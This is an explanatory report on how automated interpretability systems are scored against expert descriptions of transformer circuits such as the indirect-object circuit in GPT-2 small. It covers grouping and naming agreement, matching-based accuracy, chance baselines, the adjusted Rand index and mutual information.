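# Measuring agreement between automated and expert descriptions of neural network components

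## Components, circuits and the two things experts say about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. These computations emerge from training rather than from a developer's design, so researchers have to work backwards from the finished network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. People used to do all of this by hand, but automated systems built on language models now do some of it, especially the second step. One common way to judge such a system is to compare its account of a network with one published by human experts. Experts sort the parts into groups and describe in words what each group does, so the comparison covers both the groupings and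 the descriptions.

### The parts that researchers describe

A component is any part of a network that researchers describe as one unit. The networks in this report are transformers, the type behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for every token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

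Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) separates this operation into two halves. The query and key matrices (QK) determine the weights, and the output and value matrices (OV) determine what the head adds. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a token, they mean only that the weight on that token is high.

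An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on one token position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer, just after the non-linear function. It is large when the incoming vector matches a certain pattern, and its size sets how much of one fixed vector the layer adds. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons a less natural unit to describe than they seem. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and according to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads have the same problem.

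Learned features are an attempt to get around this problem. Researchers train a small second network to reconstruct the activations (the internal numbers) of the first. The second network has a very wide middle layer, and training pushes most of that layer's units to zero on any given input. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the original activations, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing. The reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the real activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features, and the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

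### A circuit for one task

A circuit is the set of components in a model that together carry out one task. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper tested the model on sentences that stop just before the last word, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of over 100,000 such sentences. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

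A person could solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together carry out this procedure. To check, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about who gave what to whom. The gap between the logits for the right and wrong names was still 87 per cent of its normal size. They left the MLP layers running, so their account covers only the heads.

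### Three tools for finding out what a component does

A list of 26 heads does not explain what each head does. Most of the evidence about roles comes from three tools, which the automated systems also use.

The simplest evidence about a head is its attention pattern, the list of weights it puts on the tokens of a given sentence. At the last position of the IOI sentences, a few heads in the late layers put an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. This suggests that these heads fetch the right name, but the pattern shows only where a head takes information from, not what it does with that information.

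The logit lens addresses that gap. It takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the model's own final steps to it early:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

Here h is the vector, LN is a rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that turns vectors into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The result ranks vocabulary tokens by how strongly the vector would favour them if the model stopped there. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the late heads. They took the vector at a name's position, passed it through a head's OV matrices and projected the result onto the vocabulary. Three heads copied names, each placing the same name among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

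Both of those tools are observational. Activation patching is an intervention: the researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the output of a single component with the value it had on a different prompt, and measures how the prediction changes. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the effect of a component c on a prompt x is

diff( f(x), f(x | do(c = h̃)) )

where f is the model's output, h̃ is the value taken from the other prompt, and diff is some measure of change, such as the change in the logit gap between two names. A large effect means that the component matters for the prediction. The choice of the second prompt decides what the test is about: if it differs from the first only in the names, a large effect points to information about names.

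Wang and colleagues used a narrower version, path patching, which confines the replacement to chosen routes through the model. They started at the output, patching the direct route to the logits, and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) strongly supported the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 worked against it. They then looked for earlier heads that influence where the first three attend, found four, and continued this way towards the input.

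### Two claims in every row

The result of that work now serves as an expert reference, a set of groups and descriptions published by human researchers that others use to score automated systems. The version below, from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), has 18 heads in six groups. It leaves out the other eight of the original 26, which are "backup" name movers that take over the copying only when researchers disable the regular ones.

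| Group | Heads | Size | What the group does in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and mark the position of the repeated name |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from both "Johns" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
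| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which gives another signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first stood |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to |

Every row contains a claim that a group of heads belongs together and a claim about what those heads do. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other, but the two are easy to confuse because a good name seems to justify its group.

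The induction heads in the IOI circuit show that grouping components and naming them are separate decisions. While tracing the circuit backwards, Wang and colleagues found four heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. Patching alone gave no reason to separate them, since all four had the same kind of effect at the same place. The researchers used attention patterns to split them into two heads that attend from the second "John" to the first and two that attend from the second "John" to the token after the first. Someone who cared only about the effect on later heads could reasonably have kept all four together. The researchers called the second pair "induction heads", a term from earlier work on heads that continue a repeated sequence, so that after A, B and then A again the model predicts B. These heads do attend in the way the name implies, but Wang and colleagues point out that later heads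 use their output as a signal of position, which is a different function from the one in the original work. A sceptic could accept the group but want another name for it.

Comparing an automated system with experts therefore takes two measurements. Grouping agreement is how closely the system's groups of components match the experts' groups, whatever the system calls them. Naming agreement is how closely the system's description of a component or group matches the experts' description in meaning. Haklay and colleagues report both kinds of score for this reason.

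Suppose a system returns the table above but swaps the descriptions of the name movers and the previous token heads. Its grouping agreement is still perfect because the same heads are grouped together, but its naming agreement is not, because five heads now have the wrong description. Suppose instead that all the descriptions are right, but the system splits the four S-inhibition heads into two pairs and describes both as turning attention away from the repeated name. This makes the grouping wrong but not the naming, so a naming score alone would miss the mistake, just as a grouping score alone would miss the swapped descriptions.

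The same two claims appear under other terms in work on learned features. An attribution graph is a diagram of what influenced one model output, with features or neurons as its nodes. Even a heavily pruned graph has dozens of nodes, so researchers gather them into supernodes, which are groups of features or neurons with a shared role. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) includes a graph of 42 features for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model completes with "Austin". Putting certain features into one supernode is a claim about grouping, and labelling that supernode "Texas" is a claim about naming.

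However, the IOI circuit is meant to hold for every sentence of its type, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt, and the right grouping of features can depend on that prompt. In an example from Patel and colleagues, neighbouring Southern states might share one supernode in the Dallas graph, while Texas has its own. A question about a different state would presumably require grouping the same features differently.

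### Why anyone scores agreement

Expert analysis is slow. Patel and colleagues, citing earlier work with attribution graphs, say that annotating one graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in 2025 that understanding the circuits it found took a few hours of human effort, even on prompts of only tens of words. Analyzing a circuit for a whole task takes longer, and Haklay and colleagues note that past analyses have typically needed several researchers.

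Automated annotation is cheap by comparison. Patel and colleagues' system uses a language model to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for a graph of about 585. They ran it on 1,000 graphs made from snippets of Wikipedia, which they estimate would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours to annotate by hand. A second language model then picked out the graphs that looked interesting, and people reviewed ten.

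So people looked at only one graph in a hundred, and nobody checked the groups and names given to the other 990. This matters because a description is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) lists reliability at scale as an open problem, because explanations can be brittle or rest on correlation alone, and verifying them still takes substantial resources. Testing each one by experiment would require much of the labour that automation was meant to save.

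Replication-based evaluation is an easier check. An evaluator takes a network that experts have already analysed, gives it to the automated system without the published answer, and scores how closely the system's account matches the experts'. Haklay and colleagues describe this as a common approach to judging research agents in general, with benchmarks of the same design in machine learning engineering and astrophysics. Their study applies it to six published circuit analyses, including that of the 18 heads above, using a system that describes each component separately and then groups the components by those descriptions.

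## How published expert analyses become the reference

Researchers wrote these six analyses to explain a model to their peers, not to serve as answer keys. To score a system against them, Haklay and colleagues had to list the components of each circuit, assign every component to a group, and summarize the findings about each group in a few sentences. The resulting references are often more definite than the original papers.

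### The six tasks

| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Groups | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (IOI) | Continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Indirect objects (IOI) | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Greater-than | Continue "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 8, 4 |
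| Acronyms | Complete "CE" with "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one object from a list of three | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 11, 9, 7 |
| Entity tracking | Continue "Box F contains the" with the object placed in Box F earlier | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 40, 14, 5, 5 |

The Pythia-160M groups come from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), and the entity-tracking groups from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). Pythia-160M is a research model of about the same size as GPT-2 small. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, is more than fifty times larger. (One caption in the paper by Haklay and colleagues gives the coloured-objects model as GPT-2-XL, but the head numbers never go above 15, which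 fits the 16 heads per layer of GPT-2 Medium.)

Some of these references are much easier to reproduce than others. In the greater-than task, one group is the four MLP layers and the other is the eight attention heads, so a system could match the experts' grouping perfectly by sorting the components by type. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 entries belong to a single group, so that group's label strongly affects any score.

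### Choosing the components

Haklay and colleagues give their system the list of components in the circuit and the token position at which each one matters, so it never has to work out which heads belong to the circuit. The scores are computed as if the experts' list were correct, though the experts themselves were less sure of their lists.

The indirect-object reference leaves out eight backup name movers. Wang and colleagues discovered them when they disabled all three name movers at once and the gap between the logits for the two names shrank by only 5 per cent. They kept the eight heads with an effect above 2 per cent that were not already in another group, a choice they call arbitrary. In the undisturbed model, four of the eight resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the subject's first mention, and one attends to its second.

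The backup heads are grouped by when they act, not by what they normally do. A system that studied them only in the undisturbed model could describe each one correctly and still miss the experts' label. Leaving these heads out avoids that problem, but it also removes what Wang and colleagues considered the most surprising redundancy they found in the model.

Even the full list of 26 is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. The largest gap they found between the two was 3.09, compared with a normal logit difference of 3.56, so parts of the model outside the circuit must also help with the task.

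The entity-tracking list depended even more on the researchers' choice of cutoff. Path patching ranks heads by importance but does not determine how many to include. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 entries, in four groups of 50, 10, 25 and 5, and removed those that contributed less than 1 per cent to the circuit's performance, which left 72. They later repeated the analysis on Goat-7B, a version of the same model with further training on arithmetic, but started with 40 heads in the fourth group instead of 5, and 39 of them remained after pruning. The size of that group may depend more on the starting cutoff than on either model.

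The reference has 64 entries, not 72, and the difference seems to come from a further test in the same paper. Prakash and colleagues tested whether each group of heads carries the object itself, the label of the box, or the position of the object in the list. They wrote pairs of prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. For instance, one prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box, while a second lists other objects and asks about the third. If a group of heads carries position, copying their output from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt's list.

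The researchers then trained a mask, an on/off switch for each head, to find the heads that most reliably produced the predicted answer. All 40 heads in the first group carried the object. Five of the seven in the second group and 14 of the 20 in the third carried position. The reference contains exactly 40, 5 and 14 heads for these groups, plus all five from the fourth, so it appears to omit eight heads that the researchers had kept in the circuit.

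### Fixing one group for each component

A reference normally assigns each component to one correct group. The entity tracking reference is an exception because it lists head 11.23 in three of its four groups and head 12.23 in two. Its 64 entries therefore cover only 61 distinct heads.

Prakash and colleagues treat a head at one token position as a different unit from the same head at another position, so a head can belong to several groups without contradiction. Head 11.23 passes on positional information at the last token, detects it at the label of the box in the question, and collects information about the surrounding sentence at the previous mention of that label. Haklay and colleagues' table of groups lists layers and heads but not token positions, so anyone scoring from it needs a rule for overlapping groups.

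Their own system groups the components at each token position separately, so it can put one head in several groups. However, this also reveals part of the expert grouping. In entity tracking, two of the expert groups act at the last token, and the other two each have their own position. The system could still split either of the latter two groups, but it could not mix that group's members with heads at other positions.

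The indirect-object reference has the opposite problem, because it makes uncertain members look like ordinary ones. After finding two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, Wang and colleagues found three more heads that influence the S-inhibition heads through the keys, which affect where those heads attend, instead of the values, which affect what they copy. The attention patterns of these three were harder to interpret, so the researchers called 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate token head and 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" induction heads.

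Head 5.8 put an attention weight below 0.1 on the expected token, and head 5.9 also attended to tokens before the subject. Head 0.10 did not stand out in the researchers' test of duplicate detection on random tokens, although two other duplicate token heads did. The reference lists all three as full members of their groups. A system that set them apart would therefore score lower, even though the researchers had observed the same differences.

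Sorting a circuit into groups also discards the connections between them. Wang and colleagues traced which heads feed which others, and whether each one affects where the next attends or what it copies. Some descriptions in the reference mention these links, but none of the three scores that Haklay and colleagues report checks them separately. A system could match every group without working out that the S-inhibition heads affect where the name movers attend, which is the central step in the procedure.

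### Condensing the findings into descriptions

The descriptions in the reference tend to be worded more confidently than those in the papers. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that duplicate token heads copy the position of the earlier name, and reported that their attention tests only partly validated this. They did not have time to check whether the heads' matrices copy position. Haklay and colleagues state without qualification that these heads write positional information into the residual stream.

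The gap is wider for the fourth group in entity tracking. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what these five heads do, so they named the heads "structure readers" after their attention patterns, which mostly stay within the sentence segment about one box. In the reference, the heads "process the contextual structure" and provide "contextual understanding" to the next group. A system has to match this vague description, even though reporting no clear function for these heads would be closer to the original finding.

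Some caveats remain. The description of the negative name movers still presents as one hypothesis the idea that they guard against overconfident errors. The description of the induction heads covers both their general behaviour with repeated sequences and their use in this task. A judge could reasonably accept an automated description that mentioned only one.

### Testing the experts' labels again

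When their system disagreed with the references, Haklay and colleagues sometimes tested the experts' labels. They first tested the label for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, the only member of its "previous token" group. Their system's experiments did not consistently show this head attending to the previous token, so they ran the head on 150 samples from the Pile, a large text collection. It attended most to the previous token in 42 per cent of them.

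This weakens the label without refuting it. A head that picked tokens at random would attend most to the previous token in far fewer than 42 per cent of samples, except in very short texts. The experts' label also describes what the head does on indirect-object sentences, while the 42 per cent figure comes from general text. Still, "previous token head" suggests a head that attends to the previous token nearly all the time, so a system would have good reason to describe head 2.6 more cautiously.

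The second re-test covered the 40 heads called "value fetchers" in entity tracking. According to the reference, they attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues ran three tests on 500 examples:

- They counted how often each head attended most to the correct object.
- They applied the logit lens to each head's output and counted how often a wrong object from the prompt came out on top.
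- They replaced each head's output by activation patching and counted how often this raised the probability of the correct object by at least 1 per cent, which would mean that the head had been getting in the way.

A true value fetcher should score high on the first test and low on the other two. The heads below show how much the results varied.

| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Wrong object on top | Replacement helps the correct answer |
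|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 21.3 | 72% | 26% | 3% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Three did so in less than 14 per cent of examples, which is roughly the rate for choosing one of the seven objects in the prompt at random. Five heads attended most to a wrong object in more than half of the examples.

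There are some reasons to keep the label. Prakash and colleagues measured LLaMA-7B's accuracy on this task at 66 per cent, so if the 500 examples included prompts that the model gets wrong, even a perfect value fetcher might attend to the wrong object on some of them. The third test is also more favourable to the label than the other two, since no head scored above 18 per cent. But it is a weak test, because a replacement that fails to help may still do no harm, and with 40 heads doing the same job, replacing one may change little either way.

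Prakash and colleagues showed that the 40 heads together carry the identity of the object, which can be true even if some of them contribute little or have the opposite effect. When the reference applies the group's description to every head, an accurate description of head 24.5 could count as a mistake.

It isn't clear how many of the 40 labels are wrong. Haklay and colleagues highlight the ten worst heads on each test, but ten is a fixed number, not a count of the heads that failed. If ten heads did deserve a different description, a system that described all 64 entries correctly would score about 16 percentage points lower because those ten descriptions would be marked wrong. Rivalry is an unlikely explanation for the doubts, since four of the five people who wrote the entity-tracking paper also worked on the re-test.

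### How experts revise names and groups

Experts also change their minds about what to call a component. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge, reducing its loss when its prediction is wrong. But they also saw these heads lower the score of the expected token in repeated sequences of random tokens, which suggested the heads had a function outside this task.

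*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) re-described the negative name movers in more general terms, as copy suppression heads. Such a head attends to an earlier token, not necessarily a name, that the model is already likely to predict, and makes that prediction less likely. Arthur Conmy also worked on the original paper, so the new description came partly from the original team.

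The GPT-2 small reference keeps the old description, with heads 10.7 and 11.10 in one group. The Pythia-160M reference has three groups of one head each for similar behaviour. Head 9.1 is a negative name mover, 9.5 is a "negative copy suppression" head, and 8.9 is a "positive copy suppression" head. The last two have almost the same description, except that 9.5 lowers the score of the correct name, which hurts the model's answer, while 8.9 lowers the score of the wrong name, which helps.

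This split groups heads by their effect on the answer rather than by mechanism. A system that grouped heads by mechanism would have good reason to put 8.9 and 9.5 together, perhaps with 9.1, but that would count as an error against the reference. A judge would also find it hard to decide whether "lowers the score of the recipient's name" means 9.1's group or 9.5's.

The references also differ in how finely they divide the heads that detect repetition. In the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues separate duplicate token heads, which attend to a token's first mention, from induction heads, which attend to the token after it. The analysis of the coloured-objects task puts both kinds in one group. Both choices are defensible, but a system that always divided heads the same way would match one reference and not the other.

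### How far experts agree with one another

It would help to know how often two experts working separately on the same circuit would give the same answer. The references give a rough indication, because three of them describe GPT-2 small and seven heads appear in more than one.

| Heads | Indirect objects | Greater-than | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token | | Fuzzy previous token |
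| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | Year identification | |
| 5.8 | Induction | | Information bridge |
| 8.11 | | Year identification | Letter mover |
| 9.9 | Name mover | | Letter mover |

Some of these names differ more than the behaviour does. Head 9.9 copies a name in one task and a letter in the other. The names for heads 5.5 and 6.9 look further apart, but the experts may have seen the same behaviour and named it after two different tasks. In "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the token "17" occurs twice and "32" follows its first occurrence, so an induction head at the second "17" would attend to "32", as a year identification head does.

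This is not a real test of agreement, though, because the tasks differ and the researchers were not independent. Alexandre Variengien, for example, co-wrote both the indirect-object and the greater-than analyses. A proper test would have several experts group and describe the same list of components without seeing each other's answers. Haklay and colleagues report no such comparison for any of their six circuits.

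Most human checks of descriptions measure qualities like correctness, readability or plausibility, as in the studies listed in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). An expert may accept a description that they would never have written, so high ratings don't show that experts would independently agree. The paper by McDougall and colleagues includes one case of independent discovery, in which Cody Rushing identified copy suppression separately from McDougall and Conmy while studying backup behaviour. But all three worked on the same project under the same main supervisor, and a single match isn't enough to estimate a rate of agreement.

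The missing number matters because it limits how well a system can be expected to score. Suppose that 60 per cent of competent experts would give a certain head description A, and the other 40 per cent description B. Two experts picked at random would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In general, if a share p_k of experts would choose answer k, then

expected agreement between two experts = Σ p_k²

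best expected score without knowing the published answer = max p_k

In this example, always answering A is the best strategy and would match the published paper 60 per cent of the time. A system could do better only if it had information about that particular paper's answer, for instance because the paper was in its training data. If all experts would agree on the head, the highest achievable score would be 100 per cent. A score of 60 per cent could therefore mean that a system has done as well as possible or that it has got four heads in ten wrong, and we cannot tell which from the references alone.

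## Scoring whether the same components are grouped together

Grouping agreement measures whether the automated and expert descriptions put the same components together, whatever they call the groups. A system might write "cluster 3" where Wang and colleagues wrote "name movers", so an evaluator can't score the grouping by counting the components that have the right label.

*Understanding partition comparison indices* (2019) sorts measures of agreement between groupings into three families: those that match whole groups, those that count pairs of items, and those that come from information theory. Haklay and colleagues match whole groups, using a measure they call component assignment accuracy.

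### Finding the best matching

The calculation starts from a table of overlaps. Each row is an automated group, each column is an expert group, and each cell holds the number of components that the two share. Take the 27 heads of the coloured-objects circuit, and suppose that a system returned three groups, A, B and C, like this:

| | Mover (11 heads) | Content gatherer (7) | Induction/duplicate (9) |
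|---|---|---|---|
| A (11 heads) | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| B (7) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| C (9) | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The best pairing matches A with the content gatherers, B with the movers, and C with the induction/duplicate heads, for a total of 5 + 5 + 9 = 19 heads. Movers make up most of A, but pairing A with them leaves B with the content gatherers and lowers the total to 6 + 2 + 9 = 17.

Component assignment accuracy is this best total divided by the number of components:

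component assignment accuracy = (1/N) · max_σ Σ_i n_{i,σ(i)}

Here N is the number of components, n_ij is the number of components in both automated group i and expert group j, and σ pairs each automated group with a different expert group. In the example, the score is 19/27, or about 70 per cent.

With three groups on each side there are only six matchings to try. Seven groups allow 5,040, which is still easy for a computer, but fifteen allow more than a trillion. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It first turns overlaps into costs, by subtracting each cell from the largest overlap in the table (here 9). It then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that whole row, and does the same for each column. Every matching uses exactly one cell per row and one per column, so these subtractions change the cost of all matchings by the same amount and leave the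 best one unchanged. The example becomes:

| | Mover | Content gatherer | Induction/duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 0 |

No cost is negative, so a matching made entirely of zeros must be the best. B has a zero only under the movers, so it is matched to them, which leaves the content gatherers for A and the induction/duplicate heads for C. If the zeros didn't allow a complete matching, the algorithm would keep shifting costs between rows and columns until they did.

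The automated and expert descriptions often have different numbers of groups, so the evaluator adds empty groups to whichever has fewer. A group matched with an empty one adds nothing to the score, which limits how high the score can be. For example, a system that returns four groups for the 18 indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small can match at most four of the six expert groups, so it can score at most (4 + 4 + 3 + 3)/18, or 78 per cent. If a system returns too many groups, the components in the groups left without an expert match don't count towards its score.

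The arrangement of the leftover components doesn't affect the score. Suppose a system finds 30 of the 40 value fetchers in the entity-tracking circuit. It loses credit for ten heads whether it puts the other ten in one separate group or splits them into five groups of two, although most people would call the second answer worse.

There is some evidence that people prefer groupings that keep items of the same kind together. In *A comparison of Extrinsic Clustering Evaluation Metrics based on Formal Constraints*, Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2009) showed eight volunteers pairs of alternative groupings of Spanish news stories and asked which was better. Each pair tested one principle. In 36 of the 40 judgements on this principle, the volunteers preferred joining two groups of stories on the same topic to leaving them apart. The study used news stories rather than attention heads, but it's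 hard to see why the preference would reverse for a circuit.

### What a grouping scores without any analysis

A score of 70 per cent means little until we know what a system could score by chance. Haklay and colleagues don't report a chance level for component assignment accuracy, but we can calculate one from the published group lists. Every figure in the table below and the worked examples in the rest of this section come from our calculations on those lists, not from results in their paper.

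| Circuit | Everything in one group | Every component alone | Grouped by token position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 4/18 (22%) | 6/18 (33%) | 10/18 (56%) |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 4/14 (29%) | 7/14 (50%) | 8/14 (57%) |
| Greater-than | 8/12 (67%) | 2/12 (17%) | 8/12 (67%) |
| Acronyms | 4/8 (50%) | 3/8 (38%) | 7/8 (88%) |
| Coloured objects | 11/27 (41%) | 3/27 (11%) | 20/27 (74%) |
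| Entity tracking | 40/64 (63%) | 4/64 (6%) | 59/64 (92%) |

The scores in the "one group" column depend only on the size of the largest expert group, so the same uninformative answer scores 22 per cent on one circuit and 67 per cent on another. This also makes an average over the six circuits hard to interpret.

The last column matters most, because Haklay and colleagues' system starts with the components already sorted by token position. In GPT-2 small, the seven duplicate token and induction heads act at the second mention of the subject. The nine S-inhibition heads and name movers of both kinds act at the end of the sentence, and the two previous token heads act just after the first mention of the subject. A system that only separated heads by these positions would match four of the seven, four of the nine and both of the last two, for a total of 10 out of 18.

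On entity tracking, grouping components by position alone, with no account of what they do, scores 92 per cent. It misplaces only the five position transmitters, which it groups with the 40 value fetchers because both act at the last token. On greater-than, all twelve components act at the last token, so position can't separate them, but sorting by component type still gives a perfect score.

Two rows depend on assumptions. The Pythia figure is based on the assumption that the heads act at the same positions as the heads with the same names in GPT-2 small. For the acronym figure, the letters of the acronym count as one position and the capital letters of the words as another; a finer division would lower the figure.

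Random groupings give a better chance level. The evaluator keeps the sizes of the system's groups, shuffles the components among them, scores the result, and repeats this many times. For small circuits, we can go through every possible shuffle. On the greater-than circuit, random groups of eight and four components score 60 per cent on average and never below 50 per cent. On the acronyms circuit, random groups of four, three and one average 57 per cent.

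For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, an evaluator should shuffle components only within each token position, since the system could not have mixed positions. Random groupings with the expert group sizes at each position then average 65 per cent. This is higher than the 56 per cent for position alone because the shuffle also uses the correct number and sizes of groups. A real system isn't given those, so the evaluator should shuffle each run using the group sizes that run produced.

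The chance level can then go into the score:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The chance-corrected score is 0 for a grouping no better than a random one and 1 for a perfect match. On the indirect-object circuit, a system that places 14 of 18 heads correctly has a raw score of 78 per cent but a corrected score of 0.36.

Random groupings are also the usual control for supernodes in attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its supernodes with matched random groups because the field has no standard grouping method to compare against. Patel and colleagues show why the success rate expected from blind guessing is too low a baseline. In one of their tests, a language model reads a group's description and picks which of ten features belongs to the group. Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time, but the model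 succeeds 22.1 per cent of the time even when the groups are random, presumably because another model wrote the description from the group's actual members and so included hints about them.

### Counting pairs of components

Pair counting avoids the matching problem by comparing, for every pair of components, whether the system and the experts put them in the same group. The simplest such measure, the Rand index, is the share of pairs on which the two agree. It is misleading for circuits with many small groups. The 18 indirect-object heads form 153 pairs, and the experts separate 133 of them, so a system that puts every head in its own group agrees with the experts on 87 per cent of pairs.

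Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, introduced the correction that most people now use, the adjusted Rand index:

ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E), with E = A·B / T

Of the T possible pairs of components, the system groups A together, the experts group B together, and both group S together. E is the number of pairs we would expect both to group together by chance. The system groups a fraction A/T of all pairs together and the experts a fraction B/T, so if the two groupings were unrelated, E would be about T · (A/T) · (B/T) = A·B/T.

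Take the position-only grouping of the 18 heads, with groups of 7, 9 and 2. A group of n components contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so:

A = 21 + 36 + 1 = 58

B = 6 + 6 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 20

S = 20, since no expert group spans two positions

E = 58 × 20 / 153 ≈ 7.6

ARI = (20 − 7.6) / (39 − 7.6) ≈ 0.40

The chance-corrected score is exactly 0 for both trivial groupings, everything together and everything apart, which improves on the raw scores. But grouping components by position alone still scores 0.40 here and 0.80 on entity tracking, because the formula corrects only for random groupings that could put any two components together.

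The obvious fix is to calculate E separately at each token position, using only the pairs at that position, and add up the results. The position-only grouping puts every pair at a position together, so E becomes 20, the same as S, and the score falls to 0. A system whose only error was merging the name movers with the negative name movers would keep most of its score, with an ordinary ARI of 0.85 and a position-adjusted ARI of 0.78.

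The other weakness of pair counting is that it gives disproportionate weight to large groups. A group of 40 heads contains 780 pairs and a group of five contains ten, so in entity tracking the value fetchers account for 88 per cent of the pairs that the experts put together. If a system puts each of the five structure readers in its own group but otherwise matches the experts, it misses an entire expert group, yet its ARI is still 0.99. If it instead splits off five of the 40 value fetchers, its ARI drops to 0.82. Component assignment accuracy gives these two errors similar scores, 94 and 92 per cent.

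The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the indirect-object circuit. Removing one head from the S-inhibition group breaks three pairs, while splitting both two-head groups (the previous token heads and the negative name movers) breaks only two. So the ARI is lower for one stray head (0.91) than for the loss of two whole groups (0.94). Amigó and colleagues tested this intuition too, comparing one story split off from a topic of five with four two-story topics each split in half. All 40 judgements favoured the single stray story, although both errors break four pairs.

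In a very small circuit, moving any single component to a different group also changes the ARI a lot. In the acronyms circuit, grouping head 5.8 with the letter movers instead of on its own lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.71.

### Measuring shared information

Information theory offers a different way to compare groupings. Suppose somebody picks a head at random and tells you only its automated group. Mutual information is how much this reduces your uncertainty about its expert group, on average, measured in bits:

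MI = Σ_ij (n_ij/N) · log₂( N·n_ij / (a_i·b_j) )

Here a_i and b_j are the sizes of automated group i and expert group j, and cells with no overlap contribute nothing. For the 18 indirect-object heads, identifying a head's expert group takes 2.53 bits of information on average, and token position provides 1.38 of them.

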